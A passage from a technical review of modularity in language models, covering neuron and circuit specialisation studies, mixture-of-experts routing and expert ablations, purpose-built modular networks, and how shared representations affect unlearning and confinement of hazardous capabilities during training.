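To check whether the tasks themselves created the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got 77 per cent of the language pairs right but only 3 to 9 per cent of the pairs in the other domains, where guessing would get 25 per cent. It did worse than chance in those domains because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair.

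In GPT-2, the only division was between language and everything else. Without the language tasks, the difference between domains was small and of borderline statistical significance. This is good evidence that the prompts and the method do not produce four domains by themselves. It doesn't show that specialised neurons make a model better at reasoning, since GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. Attribution patching may also find little if a model gives the same answer to both prompts.

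Han and colleagues suggest that models become modular because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another. A need to save energy might explain modularity in brains, but it cannot explain it in neural networks, which save no energy by keeping neurons inactive. They also suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, but the evidence for this is thin. All six models are transformers trained on text written by people, so they are not an independent test of how intelligence must be organised. Also, nobody has used brain scans to check which brain network many of these tasks engage.

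### Modules with no overlap by design

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report modules that share no neurons in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their method sorts neurons and texts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts. Some groups seemed to deal with programming, mathematics or writing. With 20 groups instead of 10, the writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing.

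The lack of overlap is a rule of the method, which assigns every neuron to exactly one group. It chooses the groups by maximising

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \times B,$$

where $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on their own group's texts and $B$ is higher when the groups are of similar size. Nothing in this formula directly penalises a neuron for also being active on another group's texts. Yu and colleagues describe the rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function, and say that one could look for its other functions afterwards.

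The groups still carry information about a text's category. Their average activity was low on texts from other categories, and a simple classifier could identify a text's category 82 per cent of the time from the activity of 15 groups in the largest model, compared with 79 per cent using groups from k-means, a standard clustering method. But Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so their evidence shows which neurons tend to be active together on which topics, but not whether removing one group would leave the functions of the others intact.

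### Circuits for language and for reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, reached a more mixed conclusion about five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared "formal" tasks, which require correct language, with "functional" tasks, which use language to do something else, such as recalling a capital city. For each task, they found a circuit of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuit had to preserve at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when the connections outside it carried signals from an altered prompt.

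Circuits for pairs of formal tasks had a median overlap of 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for pairs of one formal and one functional task. By this measure, the models had no distinct language network, since formal tasks shared only slightly more with one another than with functional tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even circuits for different versions of the same task overlapped by only 30 to 66 per cent on average, which makes the low overlap between different tasks less surprising.

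Hanna and colleagues then tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task, on a scale where 0 is the score on the altered prompt and 1 is the full model's score. The medians were 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. All these scores are low, but the tasks still clustered into formal and functional groups, and the division was clearer when circuits were built from whole components or single coordinates. This measure can differ from overlap because a few shared connections may account for most of a circuit's performance, while overlap counts all connections equally.

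This fits reasonably well with what Han and colleagues found. Both studies separate language from other abilities when they measure effects on performance. Their results differ more on overlap, but the two groups counted different things. Hanna and colleagues counted as "neurons" the coordinates of what each component writes to the residual stream, which has no natural axes, while Han and colleagues counted the neurons inside the MLP blocks.

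Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separated what a prompt looks like from what the model has to do with it. Arithmetic problems written in numerals and in words had relatively similar circuits. But calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and writing it out in words had different circuits, even though both tasks start from the same expression. So the appearance of the prompt cannot explain all the sharing between arithmetic tasks.

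They also compared two tasks that seem to need the same operation: finding which part of an expression to calculate first, and finding the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task well. Overall, the arithmetic and language circuits were largely separate, but Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove independence, since a few shared connections could be crucial to both.

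### Blocks and neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how far the overlap between tasks depends on the size of the parts being compared. Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons, and one task uses the first hundred while another uses the second hundred. The tasks share no neurons, but both use the block, so removing it harms both.

Their experiments used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found two circuits for each task, one made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks and the other of single MLP neurons. For the circuits of larger parts, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For the neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. In one model, all six circuits of larger parts shared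 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues had likewise found every MLP block in every circuit.

The neuron circuits also varied widely between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani first found a circuit for each example, then kept the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The shared parts made up 89 per cent of a typical example's circuit when the circuits were built from heads and blocks, but only 4 per cent when they were built from neurons. A model may therefore use largely different neurons for two addition problems. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task, so their lists could hide the same variation. A domain's "module" might be a pool of neurons, of which the model uses only a few for each problem.

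Which parts are identified as important also depends on the method. Li and Subramani estimated importance in two ways. For heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. The contrast between blocks and neurons held under both methods, so it is much more trustworthy than any particular list of parts.

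### Why other studies find mixed neurons

A neuron can be both specialised and polysemantic, so the many reports of polysemantic neurons do not rule out specialised ones. A neuron's place on one task's list means that it affects that task, not that it represents only one thing. For example, it might respond to plural subjects and negation, which both matter to grammar, and also to recipes, which none of the 46 tasks tested.

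The lists also cover only a small part of each model. Even if no two tasks shared a neuron, 46 lists of 0.1 per cent would include only 4.6 per cent of the neurons. At least 95 per cent are on no list, and these could still be highly mixed.

Single neurons could not separate the tasks in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, but those networks were tiny. The models in Han and colleagues' study have more than a million neurons each, and the study compares only the most influential ones. Yu and colleagues mention earlier work in which different functions activated heavily overlapping sets of neurons. This overlap is also compatible with separate lists of influential neurons, because a neuron can be active during a task without affecting the answer, as neuron B was.

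### Learning an operation once or twice

The findings about whether networks reuse circuits are harder to reconcile. The small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned addition twice when the numbers came in through different inputs, yet Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for sums in numerals and in words. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports even more sharing in GPT-2 Medium, where about 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuit for naming who receives an object were also in the circuit for naming an object's colour.

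Li and Subramani object that shared components may be ones that every task needs, in which case sharing them is weak evidence that two tasks use the same method. This is a fair objection to counting shared heads, but the GPT-2 study also intervened on the heads and found that the two circuits worked in largely the same way.

Size and design may explain the difference. Csordás and colleagues think small networks duplicate operations because the same weights have to move data and transform it, which makes it hard to send data from two places to the same adder. Transformers have attention heads to move data, so they may have less need for duplicates. Lack of space may also force networks to share weights. When Csordás and colleagues taught a network a series of image tasks and froze the weights each one used, later tasks reused few of the frozen weights until the free ones ran out. A language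 model must learn a huge number of tasks, so it may have little room for duplicates.

If shared parts perform the same operation, they should help predict what a model can do. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests this by finding an arithmetic circuit in one format and using it to predict which individual problems a model will get right in another.

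## Mixture-of-experts and purpose-built modular networks

An ordinary transformer has only the modules that form during training. Engineers can also divide a network into parts before training, as most do for the largest language models, including the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. In most layers of these mixture-of-experts models, many separate sub-networks, called experts, replace the single block of MLP neurons, and each token goes through only a few of them.

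Engineers adopted the mixture-of-experts design mainly because it saves computation. By design, the experts have separate weights and most of them are idle at any moment, but despite their name, they don't necessarily each have their own subject, such as law or chemistry, or their own function.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Let $x$ be the list of numbers that the residual stream holds for a token. A small component called the router has a list of weights $r_i$ for each expert and computes a score $s_i = r_i \cdot x$. It turns the scores into probabilities,

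$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and picks the $k$ experts with the highest ones. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}\, E_i(x).$$

Dividing the chosen experts' probabilities by their sum gives weights that add up to 1. Qwen3 rescales the probabilities this way, while DeepSeekMoE uses them as they are (Li, Ma and colleagues, *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026).

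Here is a case with four experts, $k = 2$ and invented numbers:

| Expert | Score | Probability | Rescaled weight | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | (10, 0) | (7.3, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | (0, 10) | (0, 2.7) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | – | not computed | – |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | – | not computed | – |

The layer adds (7.3, 2.7) to the stream. Another token with scores −1, 2, 0 and 1 would use experts 2 and 4, so both tokens would use expert 2.

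There are two ways to ablate expert 1 here. Setting its output to zero leaves (0, 2.7). Preventing the router from selecting it brings in expert 3 as a substitute and raises expert 2's weight to 0.73. The second method does less damage if the substitute can do the same job, so results from the two methods are hard to compare.

Engineers let several experts work on each token because this allows many more combinations. A layer with eight large experts that uses one per token has eight options. If we cut each expert into eight smaller ones and use eight of the 64, the computation per token stays about the same, but the layer has 4.4 billion possible combinations. A token in a French recipe could use some experts that suit French and others that suit cooking. The drawback is that a function will usually involve several experts, and each expert will take part in many functions.

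All tokens usually share the same attention layers, because attention has to connect tokens that often go to different experts. Attention heads and any expert in a later layer must therefore be able to read each expert's output, so all experts write to the same residual stream. Each expert also receives everything the stream holds for its token, so the design does not encapsulate it in Fodor's sense, although its weights may filter out most of that input.

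### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use different experts for different subjects. They took multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and sorted them into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they averaged the probability that the router gave each expert, normally at the last token of the question, and ranked the experts by that average.

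Expert rankings were very similar across domains. In all three models, two domains' top experts overlapped by about 87 per cent on average, by the same measure that Han and colleagues used for neurons. In a model that uses eight experts per token, two domains therefore typically shared seven or eight of their top eight.

Wang and colleagues call the most consistent of these experts a "standing committee". To qualify, an expert had to rank among the top $k$ in more than 80 per cent of domains and have a good combination of high average rank and low variation. The table gives the results for three sample layers of each model:

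| Model | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 3–4 | 61–71% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 2–3 | 30–44% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 3–5 | 51–67% |

In the OLMoE layers, the committees did not receive most of the routing, contrary to the paper's abstract. But their members still received, on average, at least 13 times as much routing as the experts outside the committee.

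An expert that is active in every domain can still have a specialised role. The router repeatedly sent words such as "the" and "in", and question openers such as "which" and "suppose", to the same committee members, while it spread technical terms over many experts. In Anderson's terms, a committee member might have one working, such as handling sentence structure, and many uses.

The method may also exaggerate the overlap. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whatever their subject, so the last token is a poor place to look for differences. Wang and colleagues' supplementary evidence from ordinary web text should have less of this problem. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that unrelated prompts can activate nearly identical experts while a model processes them, but that the active experts differ once it starts generating text.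 A committee found at the end of the prompt might therefore be less dominant a few words later.

They also offer an explanation for the committee. The router's scores are a linear function of the token's internal state, so two tokens with similar states must get similar scores. If the states of all tokens have something in common, such as information about syntax, the router will tend to send them to some of the same experts. On this view, specialisation comes mostly from how the model arranges its representations rather than from the router itself.

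### Whether the committee is essential

To test whether committees matter, Wang and colleagues removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The model normally answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. This fell to 12 per cent when they removed the committee from layer 2, 9 per cent for layer 10 and 3 per cent for layer 26. The share of questions the model didn't answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent.

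Those are large effects, but the experiment did not remove random experts for comparison. The accuracy is also suspiciously low. In the last case, the model was right on only about 5 per cent of the questions it did answer, while random guessing among the four options would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The ablation may have disrupted how the model gives an answer more than what it knows.

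An experiment on a much larger model seems to contradict this one. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and uses eight of its 128 routed experts for each token. When they removed up to 32 of the most widely used experts, accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell by only about 11 percentage points, with no sudden collapse. They conclude that the model's common core is redundant.

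The two experiments may have removed different kinds of expert groups. Salomone and colleagues apparently chose one list of expert numbers and removed those experts from every layer. But the design doesn't connect expert 30 in one layer with expert 30 in the next, and the committees that Wang and colleagues found had different numbers in different layers. A list averaged over layers could therefore miss much of each layer's committee. The result is good evidence that Command A+ tolerates losing many busy experts, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate losing a committee.

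### Experts that are always active

Some designs provide common experts on purpose. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) explains the reason. If tokens that go to different experts all need some common knowledge, each of those experts has to learn it, which wastes space. The design therefore sets aside a few shared experts that process every token, and reduces the number of routed experts per token to keep the cost constant. With shared experts $S_1, S_2, \dots$, the output becomes

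$$y = \sum_{s} S_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x).$$

In the terms used for brains, the design replaces many spare copies with one part that every function uses.

Li and colleagues trained matched models with and without shared experts. In a model with 66 experts, two of them shared, ablating a shared expert did much more damage than ablating a routed one. They also replaced the router's choices with random ones, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this harmed the model with shared experts far less than the model without them, because the shared experts supplied so much of the output that it mattered little which routed experts were chosen.

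In Li and colleagues' models, shared experts slowed the specialisation of routing, so they do not necessarily free the routed experts to specialise. Their benefit also shrank as more experts were active. In four sizes of model without shared experts, raising the number of active experts from six to ten lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.87 to 2.23 points. With shared experts, the largest reduction was 0.58 points, and perplexity rose slightly in two of the four models.

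*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyzes theoretically when a shared expert makes learning easier, with the division of inputs held fixed. The shared expert helps when the common part of the task is better suited to one learner that sees all the inputs than to separate learners that each see one region, even if that common part is not simple.

Common experts can also form without being designed in. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared experts, and common abilities develop among its routed experts instead. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports that most experts in small image classifiers were associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts served many classes. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a standing committee of commonly used routed experts even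 though it also had two shared experts.

A shared expert, like a chip in Anderson's boom-box, makes the functions that use it harder to modify separately. Those functions can still be dissociable if each also has its own routed experts.

### Separate experts and separate functions

Bushnaq and colleagues' definition of a modular network requires different parts to run on different inputs and to do different things. A router ensures only the first of these. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out that experts can receive entirely different tokens and still learn similar functions.

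That study measured specialisation by how much the loss rises when one expert's output is set to zero. In a small model with 128 experts, the rise was 2.3 times as large after training on data repeated 32 times as after training on data seen once. With 16 experts, it was only 1.1 times as large. The training data can therefore change how replaceable the experts are, even when the architecture stays the same.

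Separate experts should at least reduce superposition, because features in different experts do not compete for the same dimensions. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, showed this in toy networks that compress 20 features and then reconstruct them. One network had a single block with six hidden dimensions and represented ten features. Another had three experts with two dimensions each and represented a similar number, eight. Any two features could interfere with each other in the first network, but interference in the second occurred only between features in the same expert.

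One drawback of this separation is that when only one expert can be active, an input containing features handled by two experts reaches only one of them. In a larger comparison, the undivided network reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the mixtures, though the gap narrowed with more experts. In a language model that uses eight experts per token, the experts' outputs combine in the residual stream, where they can interfere again.

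Language models show some of the same benefit. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code. They looked for the single neuron, and then the small group of neurons, that best detected each concept. Single neurons in experts detected concepts better than those in ordinary MLP blocks, especially in models that use a small fraction of their experts at a time. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, outperformed an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model from the same family.

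However, they tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. The router had already done some of the sorting, which may partly explain why a neuron looked clean.

### One job or many

Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to describe whole experts from the text on which each had its largest effect. Most descriptions were accurate enough for another model to predict whether a new text would activate the expert. The experts' roles were usually narrower than a subject area. For example, one expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed the abbreviations of role-playing games.

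*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), by contrast, found that the features associated with each expert covered many subjects on average, though fewer than chance would produce. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a short list of features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. It then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features would all fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and would cover about 16.6 groups if the features were random. They covered an average of 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE.

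An expert therefore seems to serve mostly unrelated features that have slightly more in common than chance would produce. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation. One possible cause is that unrelated features rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering much. Another is load balancing, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally during training. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

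The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the 20 texts on which its contribution peaked, which would favour its strongest function. Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that helps to predict the router's choice. An expert could close brackets in most of the texts where its contribution peaks and still have many other functions. Lasy and colleagues' method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so it can show that an expert serves many features but not whether a feature uses many experts.

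Much smaller experts might avoid the mixing. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes experts that are each a single rank-one piece, like the pieces of a parameter decomposition but present from the start. It reports that the experts developed clear meanings and that researchers could steer the model with them. When the same token appeared in different contexts, 86 per cent of the experts it used were different, so the router was responding to more than the token itself.

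### Removing groups of experts

If single experts are mixed, groups of them might still form modules. Salomone and colleagues tested this in Command A+. Before doing any ablations, they chose six families of 16 experts that the router favoured for particular kinds of text. A family counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing 16 random experts, and if the worst damage to any other kind of text was at most a third of the damage to its own. This is how much the loss on each kind of text rose:

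| Family removed | Rise on its own text | Largest rise on other text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 | 24% |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 | 33% |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 | 59% |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 | 35% |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | – | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed under the simple rule, but only Arabic passed after the researchers allowed for sampling error. Removing Arabic's family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49.

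The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on general questions, so the two abilities were entangled when measured by accuracy. These tests used only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures are rough. Salomone and colleagues suggest that a router can easily separate a language with its own script, while mathematics and general reasoning share computations.

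The worry about expert numbers applies here too, since families chosen independently in each layer might have separated more cleanly. A check of the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered a known division between languages and tasks, but the reported result covers which experts the router chose, not what failed when those experts were removed.

### Training experts to match brain networks

Researchers can also choose what each expert specialises in. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary pretrained model and made four copies of each layer, including its attention. They named the copies after the functions of four human brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and "world", which covers memory and links between events.

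The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 examples chosen to suit their intended roles. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on a large set of ordinary instructions. The experts largely kept their roles during this last stage, although nothing forced them to. Other methods do enforce such roles, by confining a capability to chosen weights throughout training.

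Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. The effects were less clear-cut on broader tests, where, for example, removing the world expert also harmed some social tasks. The 2026 version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, which covers models with one and three billion parameters, also reports that some groups of tasks depend on distinct experts and others on several.

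Removing the language expert lowered scores on every test, usually to the level of guessing. The router sent most tokens to that expert in the early layers, so experts in later layers probably depended on its output. The model can't do logic without the language expert, so language and logic dissociate in one direction at most. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the language network processes words before other systems use them. Although the network had only four experts and was trained to separate them, nearly every task relied on this one.

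The researchers applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. In the 2025 models, the test for language mostly picked out units in the language expert, and the test for demanding reasoning mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The test for understanding other minds did not pick out the social expert, perhaps because it had only ten pairs of examples.

### Networks assembled from modules

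A mixture of experts selects which experts process each token, but its layers always run in the same order. A neural module network, a design published in 2016, can also change how its modules are connected. To answer "What colour is the ball?", it might connect a module that finds balls to one that names colours. To answer the same question about a cube, it would keep the colour module and replace the ball module with one that finds cubes.

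This works only if the colour module does the same thing whatever it is connected to. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* that modules often fail to meet this condition. Without strong extra constraints in training, modules became coupled, so that each depended on quirks of the others. Two related designs, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and Compositional Recursive Learners, worked consistently only when modules stayed connected to the same modules as in training. Such modules have separate weights and neurons, but replacing one disturbs the rest.

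Modules can also learn the wrong function. Jarvis and colleagues imagine a module that is meant to detect red but is trained on many pictures of Ferraris. Let $r$ be 1 when something is red and $f$ be 1 when a Ferrari logo is present, and suppose the module computes $w_r r + w_f f$. If the two always occur together in training, gradient descent starting from zero gives them equal weights, $w_r = w_f = \tfrac12$. The module then outputs 1 for a red Ferrari with a visible logo but only ½ for a red ball. If the module had never received the logo as an input, $w_r$ would have been 1 and the module would have output 1 for the ball too.

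### When a partition produces specialised modules

Jarvis and colleagues turned this into a theory of when imposed divisions work. Their simplest example has eight objects, one for every combination of large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and a separate signal that identifies the object. It has to produce the steps of a route, which depend only on the features, and a memorised action unique to each object.

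The network could learn the route from the objects' features or from their identities, and either would work in training. But learning it from identities requires seeing all eight objects, while learning it from features requires only three objects whose features are linearly independent. Three objects picked at random have a 57 per cent chance of being independent, and four have a 91 per cent chance of including three that are. A network that learned the route from features alone could therefore usually handle all eight objects after seeing four.

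For linear networks with one hidden layer, Jarvis and colleagues worked out exactly what gradient descent learns:

| Division of the network | What the route depends on | Learns the route from features alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Features and identities | No |
| Separate hidden layers and outputs | Features and identities | No, though the features no longer influence the memorised action |
| Separate inputs, hidden layers and outputs | Features | Yes |

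The second division fails because the module for routes still has access to the identities and uses them. Even one unwanted signal spoils the separation in this setting. This is discouraging for engineers, because they would have to know how the task divides before they could divide the network correctly.

An experiment with images suggests that separating the hidden layers can be enough, without dividing the input. The network received an image of three handwritten digits side by side and had to classify each digit and also identify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 unrelated labels. When the two tasks shared hidden layers, learning the labels interfered with learning the digits. With separate hidden layers, the network predicted the digits well on new images, but not the labels. Both halves still received the whole image. Separate layers were probably enough because the image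 contained no separate signal that identified the whole number, so the digit half had no easy shortcut to learn.

### Comparing the architectures

The network in the last row of the table below is holistic by every measure. It has one neuron and one weight, $y = wx$, and has to answer one question when $x = 1$ and another when $x = 2$. The earlier toy network, in which all three neurons computed $c + s + p$, doesn't quite qualify, because one could still change the weights that bring in colour without changing the others.

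| | Encapsulation | Separate modifiability | Exclusive neurons | Separable subspaces | Selective use per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | Not built in, because all layers read the common stream. Untested: how much trained parts ignore. | Partial. Edits can change one fact or response, often with side effects. | Partial. The most influential neurons differ between domains, but their lists overlap. | Partial. Patching separated recall from copying in one model. Untested: a complete division of a large model. | Not built in, because every weight runs on every token. In a small model, only about 2% of weight pieces were needed at each token. |
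| Mixture of experts | No. Each expert receives everything the stream holds for its token. | Experts have their own weights, but one expert can serve many features. Untested: the side effects of editing one full-sized expert. | Each neuron belongs to one expert, but not to one function. | Experts have separate hidden dimensions. Untested: whether they write to separate subspaces of the stream. | Yes for routed experts, which the router chooses for each token. No for shared experts and ordinary attention. |
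| Assembled modular network | Possible, if engineers control what each module receives. One unwanted input can defeat it. | Uncertain. Modules have their own weights but may work only with their training partners. | Yes between modules, by design. Not guaranteed for functions within a module. | Yes where modules have separate hidden layers. Untested: whether their signals stay separate where they meet. | Yes if the network selects modules for each question. No in the divided digit network, where both halves always run. |
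| Fully holistic toy network | No. Both answers depend on the same stored number. | No. Any change to $w$ changes both answers. | No. The only neuron serves both questions. | No. One dimension cannot be divided. | No. Both questions use the same weight. |

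## What shared representations change for safety analysis

Safety researchers usually divide a model so they can work on one part at a time, for example to remove a dangerous capability, detect an internal state such as deception, change one behaviour, or certify the whole system by checking each part. The first three jobs would be simple if components and representations were matched one to one, because each job would involve a single component. Sharing complicates all four jobs, but the problems depend on the kind of sharing, and sharing sometimes helps.

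### Removing a capability from a trained model

If one component held a dangerous capability and nothing else, developers could delete that component without harming the model's other abilities. Anyone who wanted the capability back would have to train it from scratch. But deleting a component shared by many representations also damages harmless knowledge, and if several components hold copies of the capability, deleting one leaves the capability in place.

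Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model by training it further, using a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other texts. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a prominent method, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction while keeping its activations on the retain set close to their original values.

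Many researchers suspected that shared representations worsen the side effects of unlearning, but earlier tests had varied the data or the unlearning method rather than the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles, using a procedure that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. They applied three unlearning methods and compared the models at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, including RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one. With the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. This is good evidence that sharing causes some of the damage, although the training procedure may also have changed the models in other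 ways.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that similarity in meaning between the forgotten texts and other texts helps predict which other knowledge unlearning will damage, whichever algorithm one uses. This agrees with *RippleBench*, which found that the damage decreases with distance from the removed topic.

Harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge may also share a representation. The *ConceptGuard* benchmark (Kale, 2026) contains 2,583 pairs of such uses, covering 68 concepts. Four unlearning methods made four models less able to reproduce the harmful material, but they separated the two uses poorly. A shared representation would explain this, because erasing it would impair both uses. The benchmark measures only behaviour, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

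Unlearning can also leave the knowledge in the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2 to 44.1 per cent (guessing would get 25). They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed, and accuracy rose to 78.3 per cent. Those instructions could hardly have retaught the model the biology, so most of it must still have been in the weights.

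### Confining a capability while the model learns it

Developers can try to prevent this kind of sharing during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for choosing which training examples may change which weights. This lets a developer reserve some weights for a subject and delete them afterwards.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The method works as follows:

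1. On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
2. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. On the remaining articles, they train all the weights as usual.
4. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the model had lost its knowledge of biology by retraining it on biology text and counting how many tokens it needed to catch up with an ordinary model. It needed 92 million, as did a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million. Selective gradient masking slightly reduced general performance, by about as much as training with 5 per cent less computation would.

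Labels are never complete, since an article on medicine may contain a good deal of biology. Sharing helps here because a component that handles a subject in general can also absorb unlabelled text about it. In a smaller experiment, the unwanted knowledge was Spanish, and the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of that amount. The labelled text had already made the reserved weights good at Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly changed those same weights.

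Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added four small modules to every layer of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Like Bushnaq and colleagues with their weight pieces, they scored knowledge of a subject as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. Removing a module lowered the score about as much as leaving the subject out of the training data, and this also held for models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. When half the labels were missing, the average score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtered data, so the modules had again learned much of what was in the unlabelled text.

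A model still scores above zero on a subject left out of its training data. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" scored 0.65 on it, presumably because predicting those stories mostly requires ordinary English. Removing a module can therefore remove only the abilities that its subject does not share with other subjects. Roland and colleagues accept that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

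### Moving knowledge after training

Both of those methods must start before the model learns the subject. Jin and colleagues instead tried to move hazardous knowledge that models had already learned into new experts. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from those the model used more on hazardous texts than on ordinary ones. They trained the new experts only on hazardous texts and the old ones only on ordinary texts, while training the router to keep the two groups separate. They then removed the new experts and lightly applied RMU to the rest of the model to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

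Accuracy on hazardous biology in Qwen3.5 depended on both steps:

| Added experts | Rest of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Unchanged | 83.2% |
| Removed | Not cleaned | 62.9% |
| Kept | Cleaned | 80.8% |
| Removed | Cleaned | 32.4% |

The rest of the model could still answer many of the questions after the added experts were removed. When the rest was cleaned, the experts restored nearly all of the original accuracy. Much of the knowledge therefore seems to have been stored in both the experts and the rest of the model, which is why removing the experts was not enough by itself. It still mattered which experts were removed. In another model, removing the added experts lowered accuracy from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9 per cent.

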